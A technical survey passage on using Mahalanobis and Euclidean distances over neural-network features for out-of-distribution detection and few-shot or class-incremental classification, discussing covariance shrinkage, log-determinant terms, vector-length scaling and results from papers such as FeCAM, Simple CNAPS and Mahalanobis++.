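| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.29% | 69.77% | 65.65% | 69.42% | 73.36% |

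At least one of the two simpler distances beat both full-covariance versions in every case except the easy noise images. Of the four distances, plain Euclidean did best three times and standardised Euclidean once.

Sample size can't explain all of this. The shared covariance is estimated from 50,000 images in both networks, which is ample for about 2,000 dimensions. If a shortage of samples were the main problem, the shared covariance should clearly beat the per-class version. It does slightly better on SVHN but worse on both pairs of CIFAR datasets, by 7.7 and 3.8 percentage points. The CIFAR pairs are the near OOD cases, where directions unrelated to the classes mostly add noise. Estimating the variance in those directions more accurately doesn't make them informative.

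The per-class result on CIFAR-100 is also hard to interpret. Each class has only 500 training images, far fewer than the 1,664 activations, so its covariance matrix has no inverse.

Maciejewski and colleagues found the expected gap between training and test images. For the CIFAR-10 network, the t-statistic comparing their distances averaged 40.1 with per-class covariance and between 8.7 and 8.9 with the other three distances. Euclidean distance uses no covariance matrix, and the error in a mean of 5,000 images is tiny, so estimation error can't explain its gap. The network most likely places training images closer to their class means than it does new images, so held-out images are needed even when the covariance estimate is good.

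### A distance that overfitted its calibration set

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, which studies a robot that reads industrial gauges. They wanted to sort the robot's camera videos into successful readings, known kinds of failure (such as a partly hidden gauge) and unfamiliar conditions (such as glare). They trained two networks to predict the next video frame, one on successes and one on failures. They set each network's threshold at a chosen percentile of its scores on a calibration set, which contained 45 successes for the first network and 37 failures for the second. A video whose scores exceeded both thresholds counted as unfamiliar.

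Mahalanobis distance scored highest of the seven measures Ho and colleagues tested. With thresholds at the 95th percentile, it identified 100% of unfamiliar videos, 95% of failures and 95% of successes. The next best measure on unfamiliar videos, the error in predicting the next frame's representation, scored 77%, 89% and 76%. They still preferred the prediction error, with thresholds at the 90th percentile, where it scored 91% to 92% on all three groups. They judged Mahalanobis distance prone to overfitting the calibration set and thought it could reject valid readings that merely looked different.

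Their caution seems justified, because a perfect score on unfamiliar videos is easy to achieve if almost everything outside the calibration set is far from that set's mean. The videos contain many frames, but frames from the same video are nearly alike, so there were few independent examples for estimating a covariance matrix. The distance also flagged unfamiliar videos, which lasted about ten seconds, about six seconds before a human observer noticed a problem.

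High scores on new videos would be evidence against overfitting, but the reported 95% scores on successes and failures may come from the calibration videos. The test set had 45 successes and 37 failures, and no whole number of videos out of either total is exactly 95%. The scores do match the percentile used to set the threshold, as one would expect on the calibration videos.

Ho and colleagues also tried shrinkage and dimensionality reduction. Both made the distance more stable but less able to distinguish ordinary videos from unfamiliar ones.

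### Judging new inputs against held-out members

The simplest remedy is to split each class's examples into two parts. We estimate the mean and covariance matrix from one part, then measure how far the held-out members in the other part lie from that mean. A new input's farness is then the share of held-out members that lie closer to the mean than the input does. This corrects for the inflated distances.

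Comparing a sample's distance from each class mean with the distances of that class's held-out members also helps when classes have different numbers of samples. In the example with 5,000 samples of A and 2,500 of B, suppose the means are 10 standard deviations apart. A typical new member of B is about 100 from B's mean and 59 from A's, so raw distance wrongly places it closer to A. But about half of B's held-out members are further than 100 from B's mean, while only about 11% of A's held-out members are further than 59 from A's mean, so the comparison correctly favours B.

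Holding out examples leaves fewer for estimating the covariance matrix, which is a problem when data are scarce. *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025), which tests whether a text belongs to a target class, avoids this by adding the new text to the class's examples before computing the mean and covariance matrix. If the class is Gaussian, the squared distances of points used in the fit follow a beta distribution multiplied by a constant, so the method can take its threshold from that distribution.

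Neither remedy restores the separation lost to a poor covariance estimate. Within a single class, both leave the order of the distances unchanged, so the AUROC for a given estimate stays the same. Raising the AUROC requires more samples, fewer dimensions or a simpler covariance matrix. Linderman and colleagues found that a model with a full covariance matrix for each class stopped improving at OOD detection at about 128 dimensions.

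### The cross-validated distance between classes

Small samples also distort the distance between two class means. Even if two classes have identical distributions, their sample means differ, and because the distance squares the differences, these errors add up across dimensions. With 20 samples from each class in 2,000 dimensions, the squared distance averages 2,000 × (1/20 + 1/20) = 200 even when the true covariance matrix is used, so the classes appear to be about 14 standard deviations apart when the true distance is zero.

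Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare patterns of brain activity, since each measurement is noisy. Their solution is the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, often called the "crossnobis" distance. One divides the data into two independent halves, computes both class means in each half, and multiplies the two differences:

D²_cv = (a₁ − b₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a₂ − b₂)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the means of classes A and B in the first half, and a₂ and b₂ are their means in the second. A real difference between the classes appears in both halves and contributes to the product. Random errors in the two halves are independent, so their product averages zero.

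When the samples from the two identical classes above are split in half, each half has 10 samples per class. The cross-validated squared distance averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 9, so a value of 200 would be overwhelming evidence of a real difference. About half the values are negative and have no real square root, but they are needed for the average to be zero.

In *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis*, Walther and colleagues (2016) compared this distance with other measures in simulations and four sets of brain scans. They preferred it to correlation distance and classifier accuracy, partly because its zero point has a clear meaning.

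Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) showed in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* that for identical classes, splitting the data into two parts doubles the variance of the estimated squared distance. If the data are split into M parts and the estimate is averaged over all pairs of different parts, its variance is M/(M − 1) times that of the ordinary estimate, so using five parts increases the variance by only 25%.

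Diedrichsen and colleagues also showed that the ordinary distance can lead to wrong conclusions. They simulated pure noise for four experimental conditions, with a correlation of 0.15 between the noise in neighbouring conditions, and tested which of two models of similarity better fitted the distances. Neither model was right, so each should have fitted better half the time. One model fitted better 76.8% of the time with ordinary distances, but the split was 50% each with cross-validated distances. They point out that a condition with fewer measurements also appears further from all the others, as the class with 20 samples did above.

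To apply the method to a neural network, one would split each class's example inputs into separate groups. Even with this split, *Representational models* notes that the distance is unbiased only if the covariance matrix is estimated correctly. For Gaussian classes, an inflated inverse covariance matrix multiplies the expected squared distance by a constant. The distance between identical classes still averages zero, but distances between different classes are too large on average.

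A single new input has only one representation, so it can't be split this way. One can still split the class's samples in half, estimate the class mean from each half, and multiply the input's differences from the two means. This removes the d/n that noise in the class mean adds to the squared distance. The input's own variation around its class mean remains, so the result for a real member of the class averages d instead of zero.

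## Clusters of unequal size, spread and shape

Clusters differ most when a classifier has to learn new categories after its original training. Researchers call this few-shot learning when each new category has only a few examples, and class-incremental learning when new categories arrive in batches. Class means suit both settings, but *FeCAM* found that categories the network never trained on form wider clusters than the original ones. Some categories may also have far fewer examples than others.

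### Treating every cluster as round

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, ignored these differences. They trained a network on many small practice tasks. For each task, they picked some classes at random and averaged the representations of a few examples from each class to get its mean. They then applied softmax to the negative squared Euclidean distances between the representations of other images and these means, and trained the network to give the correct class a high probability. For new categories, the network stays fixed and only the means change.

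These probabilities are correct if every class is a round Gaussian cluster of the same size and all classes are equally common. Snell and colleagues expected the network to learn representations for which this simple rule is good enough. In one test, the network chose between five new categories of photograph after seeing five examples of each. It was right 68.20% of the time, compared with 51.09% for an earlier method based on cosine similarity, but they didn't test Mahalanobis distance.

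### How a broad class captures points

Using each class's own spread creates a different problem, because the nearest class may not be the most likely one. Suppose a single activation is normally distributed in each class, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in class A, and mean 10 and standard deviation 5 in class B. A value of 2 is 2.0 standard deviations from A's mean and 1.6 from B's, so B is nearer by Mahalanobis distance. But A's density at this value is 0.054 and B's is 0.022, so if the classes are equally common, the value is 2.4 times as likely to come from A.

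The distance gives the wrong answer because it leaves out part of the Gaussian density. Every density has a total area of 1, so a wide bell curve must be lower than a narrow one. The complete rule, which *Cellwise Robust Discriminant Analysis* (2026) gives in an equivalent form, picks the class with the lowest value of

D²_c(x) + log det Σ_c − 2 log π_c

The determinant det Σ_c is the product of the variances along the class's eigen-directions, so the second term penalises classes with a large spread. In the third term, π_c is the frequency of the class. For the point at 2, the first two terms add up to 4 + 0 = 4 for A and 2.56 + 3.22 = 5.78 for B, so A is the better match.

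With equally common classes, the three rules make these errors:

| Rule | Points assigned to A | Members of A misclassified | Members of B misclassified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Below 5 | Almost none | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| Mahalanobis | −2.5 to 1.67 | 5.4% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Mahalanobis with log-determinant | −3.19 to 2.36 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 3.4% |

If B were ten times as common as A, the frequency term would lower B's score by 4.6 relative to A's, and the point 2 would be classified as B. The relevant frequencies are those among the inputs to be classified, which may differ from those among the examples.

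The effect is much stronger in a real layer. Suppose the layer has 512 activations and B's standard deviation is 10% larger than A's in every direction. Members of A have an average squared distance of 512 from their own mean. If B has the same mean, their average squared distance from B is only 512/1.21 = 423. Members of A are therefore nearer to B on average unless the two means are more than 10.4 of A's standard deviations apart. With equal means, the log-determinant term raises B's score by 98 to 521, so A is the better match again.

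Adding the log-determinant still doesn't show whether an input is near any class. About 4.6% of A's members lie at least as far from A's mean as the point at 2 does, while 11% of B's members lie at least as far from B's mean as it does. The point is therefore more typical of B, although it more probably came from A. Comparing each distance with those of held-out class members corrects for unequal sample sizes, but for the same reason it can still assign a point to a broad class when the point more probably came from a narrow one.

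### Shrinkage and Simple CNAPS

When a class has too few examples for an invertible covariance matrix, shrinkage makes both the distance and the log-determinant usable. It also limits the error from variances estimated far too low. Suppose the estimated variance in some direction is 0.01 and the average variance is 1. A deviation of 0.5 in that direction adds 25 to the squared distance. Shrinking the matrix 10% of the way toward the identity matrix raises that variance to 0.109, so the same deviation adds only 2.3.

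Shrinking the covariance estimate further towards the identity matrix makes the distance more like Euclidean distance. It also makes the distance depend on the units of the activations again, because the identity matrix gives equal weight to one unit of every activation. Shrinking towards a covariance matrix estimated from all classes avoids this dependence.

Bateni, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification*, combined both kinds of shrinkage in a few-shot classifier called Simple CNAPS. The matrix for class k is

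Q_k = λ_k Σ_k + (1 − λ_k) Σ + βI, with λ_k = n_k/(n_k + 1)

Σ_k is the covariance of the class's n_k examples, Σ is the covariance of all the examples in the task, I is the identity matrix and β is a constant. With one example, Σ_k is zero, and Σ_k and Σ each have a weight of 1/2. With five examples, Σ_k has a weight of 5/6. Bateni and colleagues compute Σ around the mean of all the examples, so it also includes the variation between classes.

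Across 13 image datasets, average accuracy was 72.2% with Mahalanobis distance, 69.6% with squared Euclidean distance and 68.3% with cosine similarity. The advantage over Euclidean distance was 2.1 percentage points on new categories from the eight datasets used in training and 3.4 points on the other five datasets. The larger advantage on those five would be expected if unfamiliar categories form less regular clusters. Removing Σ from the formula lowered average accuracy only slightly, to 72.0%, though accuracy on ImageNet fell from 58.6% to 56.7%.

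Surprisingly, the method worked well with as few as four examples per class, which can vary in at most three directions. The βI term gives the covariance estimate some variance in the remaining directions. The network was also trained with this distance, so it could learn representations for which crude covariance estimates are good enough. These results don't show that the same formula would work on an ordinary classifier.

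The formula can also favour classes with fewer examples. In a direction where a class's own examples don't vary, the variance in Q_k is Σ's variance divided by n_k + 1, plus β. If Σ's variance and β are both 1, the variance in Q_k is 1.5 for a class with one example and 1.02 for a class with 50. The same deviation then adds 47% more to the squared distance from the larger class. The log-determinant would offset some of this, but Simple CNAPS leaves it out. Bateni and colleagues point out that the method's probabilities match those of a Gaussian mixture when all the classes have nearly the same matrix.

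### What FeCAM's normalisation corrects

*FeCAM* uses a separate covariance matrix for each class and makes three adjustments:

1. It takes the square root of every activation, which makes skewed distributions more symmetrical. This is a case of Tukey's power transformation.
2. It shrinks each matrix by adding γ₁ times the average variance to every diagonal entry and γ₂ times the average covariance to every other entry.
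3. It divides each entry by the standard deviations of the two activations concerned, which turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix with ones on the diagonal.

The main experiments trained a ResNet-18 with 512 activations on half of the categories, then froze it and added the others in batches. The table gives accuracy on all 100 categories after five batches of ten. ImageNet-Subset contains 100 of ImageNet's categories.

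| Distance | Adjustments | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-Subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | None | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Euclidean | Square root | 54.4% | 66.2% |
| Mahalanobis | None | 14.6% | 33.5% |
| Mahalanobis | Shrinkage | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis | Square root, shrinkage | 52.1% | 56.5% |
| Mahalanobis | All three | 62.1% | 70.9% |

Without adjustments, Mahalanobis distance does far worse than Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-100, this is partly because each class has only 500 training images, too few for an invertible covariance matrix. ImageNet-Subset has 1,300 per class, so more of the gap there may come from the wider clusters of the new classes, which could capture many images of the old ones.

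With the square root and shrinkage, Mahalanobis distance is still less accurate than Euclidean distance with the square root alone. Normalisation then raises the accuracy of Mahalanobis distance by 10.0 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 14.4 on ImageNet-Subset. It seems to replace much of the effect of the log-determinant, which *FeCAM* drops when it derives its rule from Gaussian densities.

Normalisation differs from the log-determinant, however. *FeCAM* applies the correlation matrix to deviations in their original units, so the distance corrects for correlations between activations but no longer for differences in their variance. If the activations are uncorrelated, the correlation matrix is the identity matrix and the distance is Euclidean. In the example with classes A and B, normalisation would therefore raise the average error from 4.8% to 7.9%. *FeCAM* doesn't test shrinkage combined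 with the log-determinant, so its comparison of adjustments doesn't show whether normalisation is the better correction.

A shared covariance also beat Euclidean distance. Averaged over the stages of the CIFAR-100 experiment, accuracy was 64.8% with Euclidean distance, 68.8% with a shared covariance and 70.9% with per-class covariance. The gap between Euclidean distance and *FeCAM* was larger when the network had originally trained on 20 classes instead of 50, with final accuracies of 30.6% and 48.1%. *FeCAM* also did better with a large pre-trained vision transformer, reaching 63.7% against 55.7% for Euclidean distance on a set of drawings, graffiti and other unusual images.

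When each new class had only five examples, *FeCAM* set γ₁ and γ₂ to 100. The class's own covariance then contributes only about 1% of the total variance in its matrix, so the matrix mostly describes a generic shape. *FeCAM* still beat Euclidean distance in this setting, but this result isn't strong evidence that each class's own shape matters.

### How much weight each class's own covariance deserves

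In *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, Rao, Ha and colleagues (2026) use the complete Gaussian rule, including the log-determinant, with equal class frequencies. They blend each class's own covariance matrix (weight 0.2) with the average of all the classes' matrices (2.0) and the identity matrix (0.5). The class's own matrix has only 9% of the weight if the identity matrix is left out.

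They tested this on 1,001 categories from seven image datasets, with at most 128 training images per category, using three vision transformers that learned the categories in 14 batches. These are the final accuracies for one way of updating the networks between batches:

| Pre-trained network | Shared covariance | Blended covariance | Trained linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 68.13% | 73.39% | 70.39% |
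| Sup21K | 78.20% | 81.21% | 79.50% |
| CLIP | 69.42% | 71.33% | 70.18% |

In a separate comparison, using only each class's own covariance also did worse than a trained classifier. A little information about each class's shape therefore helped, but relying on it entirely didn't.

For a class with 128 examples, Simple CNAPS would put 99% of the weight on the class's own covariance, instead of 9%. The weights most likely differ because Bateni and colleagues trained their network to work with that formula, while Rao and colleagues applied their method to representations trained for other purposes. For an existing network, 9% is probably the better guide, although the best weight should rise with the number of examples.

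Much of the useful class-specific information seems to lie in a few directions. Rao and colleagues kept only the main eigen-directions of each class's covariance and found that accuracy rose sharply as the number of directions increased to 16. They used 64 in their main experiments. Keeping fewer directions also saves memory, since 1,000 full covariance matrices for 768 activations take up more than 4.5 gigabytes at double precision.

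### One large class in a shared covariance

When every distance uses the same covariance matrix, a class's broad spread doesn't make points look closer to it. But if the matrix weights every example equally, the largest classes mostly determine it. Suppose there are 9,900 examples of a class with variance 1 and 100 examples of a class with variance 25. The pooled variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 25 = 1.24, so the pooled standard deviation is about 1.11. A typical member of the small class lies 5 units from its own mean, or about 4.5 pooled standard deviations.

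This makes many inputs from the small class look like outliers. A threshold that accepts 95% of all ordinary inputs would reject about 69% of the small class, with little effect on overall accuracy.

Giving each class equal weight, as both *FeCAM* and Rao and colleagues do, raises the shared variance to 13. A typical member of the small class is then only 1.4 standard deviations from its mean. But no single variance can suit both classes, and this one makes strange inputs near the large class harder to notice. An input 8 units from the large class's mean is 8 standard deviations away by that class's own spread, but only 2.2 by the shared one.

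Reusing an old covariance matrix for new classes has a similar problem. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) keeps the shared matrix from the initial training data and computes only the means of later classes. This takes little compute and avoids estimating a covariance from a few examples. But if the new classes are more spread out than the initial ones, their members will appear too far from their own means.

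### When the network keeps learning

*FeCAM* freezes the network after training on the first set of classes. If the network keeps training, the clusters of old classes move and change shape, so the stored means and covariance matrices go out of date. Many methods don't keep the old images, so they can't measure the clusters again.

In *Task-recency bias strikes back*, Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues (2024) found that this can favour recent classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten successive batches of ImageNet categories. Classes from early batches varied in fewer directions than later ones. This made their inverse covariance matrices, and so the Mahalanobis distances to them, larger, which biased predictions towards recent classes. Rypeść and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical errors in inverting nearly singular matrices. The broad-class effect could produce the same bias even with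 perfect arithmetic, because the recent clusters spread in more directions.

The AdaGauss paper objects to shrinkage because it artificially alters the clusters. AdaGauss instead adds a training penalty that pushes the representations to vary in every direction. To update an old class, it trains a small network to map old representations to new ones, draws random points from the class's stored Gaussian, maps them and computes a new mean and covariance matrix. With ten batches of ImageNet categories, its final accuracy was 3.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method, which updates only the means. With 20 batches, the gain was 6.8 points. The two methods also differ in other ways, so updating the covariance may not account for all of the gain.

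*Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) updates the covariance more simply. It fits a matrix W that maps old representations to new ones, then replaces Σ with WΣWᵀ, the same formula as for a change of coordinates. It also shrinks and normalises the result, as *FeCAM* does.

Any such update will contain errors, and Mahalanobis distance magnifies those in low-variance directions. If an updated mean is wrong by 0.5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 5, the error adds 0.01 to the squared distance of a point at the true mean. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same error adds 25. *Geometry-Anchored Transport Framework for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (Xu and Krawczyk, 2026) proves a general version of this. Its bound on the effect of a wrong covariance grows with the inverse square of the smallest variance. To reduce the problem,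 the paper fits the map from old to new representations by minimising its errors in Mahalanobis distance instead of Euclidean distance, which makes the map most accurate in low-variance directions.

### Outliers in the training data

A few extreme examples can inflate a class's covariance. Suppose 1% of a class's training points lie 10 standard deviations from the mean along one direction, half on each side. The estimated variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 2, and an out-of-distribution input 4 standard deviations away appears to be only 2.8 away. One solution is to use an estimator that gives outliers less influence. *Cellwise Robust Discriminant Analysis* argues that the classification rule must also tolerate new inputs in which individual measurements are wrong.

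Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, instead adjust the shared covariance for each new input. They replace Σ with Σ − ffᵀ, where f is the part of the input's representation that lies in the training data's low-variance directions. They change only these directions to preserve the main structure of the data. They intend the adjustment to reduce the covariance along the input's own direction, making the distance more sensitive there.

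The algebra suggests that the method works differently. If x is the input's full representation, inverting the new matrix gives

new D² = D² + s²/(1 − p), with p = fᵀΣ⁻¹f and s = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹f

If p is below 1, the adjustment increases the distance, as intended. But Guo and colleagues say that p is normally much greater than 1, which makes the added term negative, so the adjustment reduces the distance. In the low-variance directions, the remaining distance depends mostly on the angle between the input and the class mean after whitening, and hardly at all on the input's length.

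The method can still be useful. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, the scores of ordinary images and images of house numbers overlapped less after the adjustment. Guo and colleagues also report better detection than earlier methods in most of their tests. But the improvement may come from comparing angles, so it isn't clear evidence that outliers were the problem.

### Classes made of several groups

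A class can also consist of separate groups, such as birds in flight and close-ups of birds' heads. Suppose half of a class lies around −5 and half around 5 on one activation, each with a standard deviation of 1. The class mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 5.1. An input at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero and so seems typical, even though almost no members of the class lie near it. A member at 5 has a distance of 0.98 and so seems less typical.

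Snell and colleagues note that the mean minimises the total squared distance to a class's examples, whether that distance is Euclidean or Mahalanobis. The mean is therefore a good summary of the class, but the network may never produce a representation equal to it. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) raises this problem for language models, and its method divides activations into regions around real examples instead. However, when the regions were used to detect concepts in text, their means worked better than the real examples at all five region sizes tested. At the size most favourable to means, the average AUROC was 93.7% for means and 83.2% for real examples. Averaging similar activations therefore seems to do little harm, and the risk comes from averaging groups that are far apart.

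A more flexible covariance matrix doesn't solve this. Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar (2026), in *SPARS*, warn that a single class mean may not capture a complex distribution. They replace the network's output layer with a Gaussian rule that uses a covariance matrix for each class. The rule can describe a stretched cluster, but it still has one mean per class, so it would score 0, in the gap, as the most typical point.

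The direct remedy is to give each group its own mean. In the example, an input at 0 would then be 5 standard deviations from both group means. Snell and colleagues considered using several means per class but decided against it, because it would require a separate step to divide the examples into groups.

Venkataramanan, Benbihi and colleagues made this step part of training in *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (2023). Their method, MAPLE, periodically checks which classes the network often fails to recognise. It splits the representations of each such class with X-Means, an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself, and then treats each cluster as a separate class. A second training objective, the triplet loss, pulls members of a cluster together and pushes different clusters apart. The clusters should therefore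 become more nearly Gaussian as training continues.

To classify a new image, MAPLE keeps the principal components that account for 95% of the variance and measures the Mahalanobis distance to each cluster mean, using a shared covariance. It then assigns the image to the class that the nearest cluster came from. Splitting classes leaves fewer examples per cluster, but only the cluster means depend on these smaller samples because the covariance is shared.

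MAPLE also uses the chi-squared distribution to convert each distance into the share of a Gaussian cluster's members that would lie further from the mean. Venkataramanan and colleagues call this the probability that the image belongs to the class, but it measures how typical the image would be of that class. It would average 50% across a cluster's real members, however clearly they belong there. In the example with classes A and B, the point 2 would get 4.6% for A and 11% for B, although it has a 71% chance of coming from A if the classes are equally common.

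### When Euclidean distance is the safer choice

Euclidean distance makes sense when the network learned its representations with that distance, as in the prototypical network that Kamoi and Kobayashi tested. It is also reasonable for ordinary classifiers if the categories are the ones the network trained on and their clusters are compact.

Euclidean distance is also safer than Mahalanobis distance with an unadjusted covariance for each class, especially when there are few examples, when class spreads differ, or when the stored covariance matrices come from an earlier version of the network. In *FeCAM*'s experiment, accuracy fell from 51.6% with Euclidean distance to 14.6% with unadjusted per-class covariances. An error in a class mean changes Euclidean distances by at most the size of the error, but it can change Mahalanobis distances by many times that amount.

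Covariance can still be useful when there are few examples. Simple CNAPS and *FeCAM* both beat Euclidean distance with about five examples per class, because they shrank their covariance estimates heavily. For few-shot learning, *HyCal* (2026) combines Mahalanobis distance with cosine similarity to the class mean, a measure that doesn't depend on the estimated covariance.

For an existing network, a sensible approach is to start with Euclidean distance and test whether a heavily shrunk shared covariance improves results on held-out examples. A small contribution from each class's own covariance, along with the log-determinant term, is worth adding only if it improves them further. The test should report accuracy for each class separately, because a broad class that captures its neighbours' members may have excellent accuracy itself while lowering theirs.

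## Pretrained vision models: vector length, cluster shape and distances to all classes

The same Mahalanobis detector can work well on one pretrained network and badly on another that classifies images just as accurately. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* compares 44 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of test images correctly, and the vision transformer ViT-B classifies 84.5% correctly. But the detector's FPR@95, averaged over five OOD datasets, is 41.6% with SwinV2-B and only 25.7% with ViT-B. Müller and Hein traced much of this difference to the lengths of the representation vectors.

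### When vectors differ in length

In a Gaussian cluster with many dimensions, nearly all the vectors have about the same length, because the squared length is a sum over many activations whose random variations largely cancel. If a class's variance is spread evenly over SwinV2-B's 1,024 activations, the lengths should vary by only about 2%.

Müller and Hein fitted the usual class means and shared covariance to SwinV2-B, then drew random vectors from the fitted Gaussians. These vectors barely varied in length, whereas the model's real feature vectors varied far more, both within and between classes. In ViT-B, the lengths of the real vectors roughly matched what the Gaussian assumption predicts.

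Suppose, for example, that a class's vectors have a first activation of either 5 or 15, equally often, and a second activation that is typically 10% of the first, in either direction. The class mean is (10, 0), and the standard deviations are 5 and about 1.12. An ordinary image at (15, 1.5) has a squared distance of 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. An OOD image at (5, 1.5) has the same squared distance, although its second activation is 30% of its first, three times the usual proportion. The long vectors increase the variance of the second activation, which reduces the distance of the short OOD vector.

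If we divide every vector by its own length, the second activation becomes about 0.10 for the ordinary image and 0.29 for the OOD one. The class's standard deviation in that activation is now about 0.10, so the ordinary image is 1.0 standard deviations from the mean and the OOD image is 2.9.

SwinV2-B had the same problem. Images with longer vectors got larger distances, whether or not they belonged to a known class. Many OOD images had short vectors, so the detector accepted them. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the OOD vectors and got worse when they shortened them.

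This also explains the failures on very simple images. A plain black or other single-colour picture activates the network weakly, so its vector is often short. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. The ordinary distance failed 5 tests with one network, 10 with SwinV2-B and 14 with a third.

### Scaling every vector to length 1

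As a remedy, Müller and Hein divide each representation by its length before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances. Dividing by length would hardly change the network's own predictions, as in Oursland's scaling experiment.

With vectors scaled to unit length, all three networks passed all 17 tests. Scaling also made the shared covariance fit the individual classes better in SwinV2-B. Along a random direction after whitening, a class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about 50% before scaling and about 35% after. In ViT-B, the difference was about 22% both before and after scaling.

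These are some of the FPR@95 figures, averaged over the five OOD datasets:

| Network | Original vectors | Unit length |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% |

The last three networks in the table are the only ones that got worse. ViT-B and ViT-L were both trained with AugReg, a chosen mix of image alterations and limits on the weights. Their vector lengths already caused no problems, so scaling probably only discards useful information.

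The effect of scaling vectors to unit length can differ between networks with the same design. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) tested a ResNet-50 from a different source on the same five datasets, and scaling reduced FPR@95 from 83.86% to 45.11%. The two ResNet-50s have the same layers, so the different results most likely come from how they were trained.

### Which directions matter depends on the network

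Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the clusters that would explain these differences. They studied 22 public vision transformers that varied in size, pretraining data and fine-tuning. For each model, they fitted the usual detector to the ImageNet training images, then tested how well it separated ImageNet validation images from the same five OOD datasets.

FPR@95 ranged from 25.3% to 56.5%, and classification accuracy did not predict it well. The study's ViT-L and a DeiT3 network had nearly the same accuracy (83.6% and 83.5%), but their FPR@95 was 25.3% and 43.3%.

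They next recomputed FPR@95 using only some of the eigen-directions, starting with a few of the highest-variance ones and gradually adding the rest, then repeated this from the low-variance end. Some networks came close to their best result with only a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. A ViT pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, but not fine-tuned on ImageNet, did best using mainly the low-variance directions. This variation between networks helps explain why the earlier studies of single networks reached different conclusions about which directions matter.

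A large average difference between OOD and ordinary images in many directions didn't guarantee good detection. One version of the BEiTv2 network showed larger differences than another across many directions but detected OOD images no better. Detection depends on how large the difference is compared with the variation in the scores.

### Two properties that track performance

Janiak and colleagues compared about a dozen descriptions of the clusters with detection performance, and two of them worked best in combination.

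The first is local dimensionality, the number of directions in which representations vary within a small neighbourhood. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet of points, and about eight times as many in a solid three-dimensional cloud. The estimate uses this growth rate, measured here from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

The second is how fast the variance within classes falls off. The measure is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances along the eigen-directions, sorted from largest to smallest. A slope of −0.01 means each variance is about 1% smaller than the one before. A steep slope means most of the variation within classes lies in a few directions.

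Janiak and colleagues argue that these properties can compensate for each other. If representations vary in few directions locally, the classes must be tightly concentrated for OOD images to stand out. If they vary in many directions, an OOD image has more ways to deviate, so looser clusters suffice. Across the networks, the product of local dimensionality and the steepness of the slope correlated strongly with FPR@95.

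With so many candidate descriptions and only about 20 networks, several from the same families, some combination could correlate well by chance, which weakens the evidence. An independent set of networks would be a better test.

### Size and stretch

To explain the correlation, Janiak and colleagues split the squared Mahalanobis distance into two factors:

D² = size × stretch

Size is the squared Euclidean distance from the class mean. Stretch is a weighted average of 1/λᵢ over the eigen-directions, where λᵢ is the variance along direction i and each direction's weight is its share of the squared deviation.

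In the two-cluster example from the start, the input (4, 0.5) has a squared Euclidean distance of 16.25 from A and 6.25 from B. Its deviation from A lies almost entirely in the wide direction, so the stretch is only 0.123, and multiplying the squared distance by the stretch gives 2. Its deviation from B lies entirely in the narrow direction, where the variance is 0.25, so the stretch is 4 and the product is 25.

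A detector works best when ordinary images all get similar scores, because the threshold can then be strict. Size and stretch both varied considerably among ordinary images, but images with larger size usually had lower stretch, which partly evened out their scores. This is expected because large deviations tend to lie in high-variance directions, where stretch is low.

The theory explains only part of the behaviour. Janiak and colleagues used local dimensionality, the slope and how far the variances depart from a straight line to try to predict how the variation in ordinary scores changes when vectors are rescaled. The median rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes was about 0.54, but it varied widely between networks.

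### Adjustable length scaling

Janiak and colleagues divide each vector by its length raised to a power β, so a vector of length r gets length r^(1−β). Setting β = 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, and β = 1 scales them all to length 1. If one vector is three times as long as another, β = 0.5 reduces the ratio of their lengths to about 1.7, β = −1 increases it to 9, and β = 2 makes the longer vector the shorter one.

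The best value of β varied widely between networks and OOD datasets. To choose one without OOD images, Janiak and colleagues compute the product of the two cluster properties for values of β from −2 to 2. The product usually rises to a peak and then falls, and they choose the β at the peak. For some networks it falls and then rises, and they choose the β at the lowest point.

| Network | Original vectors | Unit length | Adjusted length |
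|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| ViT-B | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| DeiT3-L | 36.6% | 34.2% | 33.4% |
| EVA02-L | 37.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% |
| Average in the main comparison (12 networks) | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
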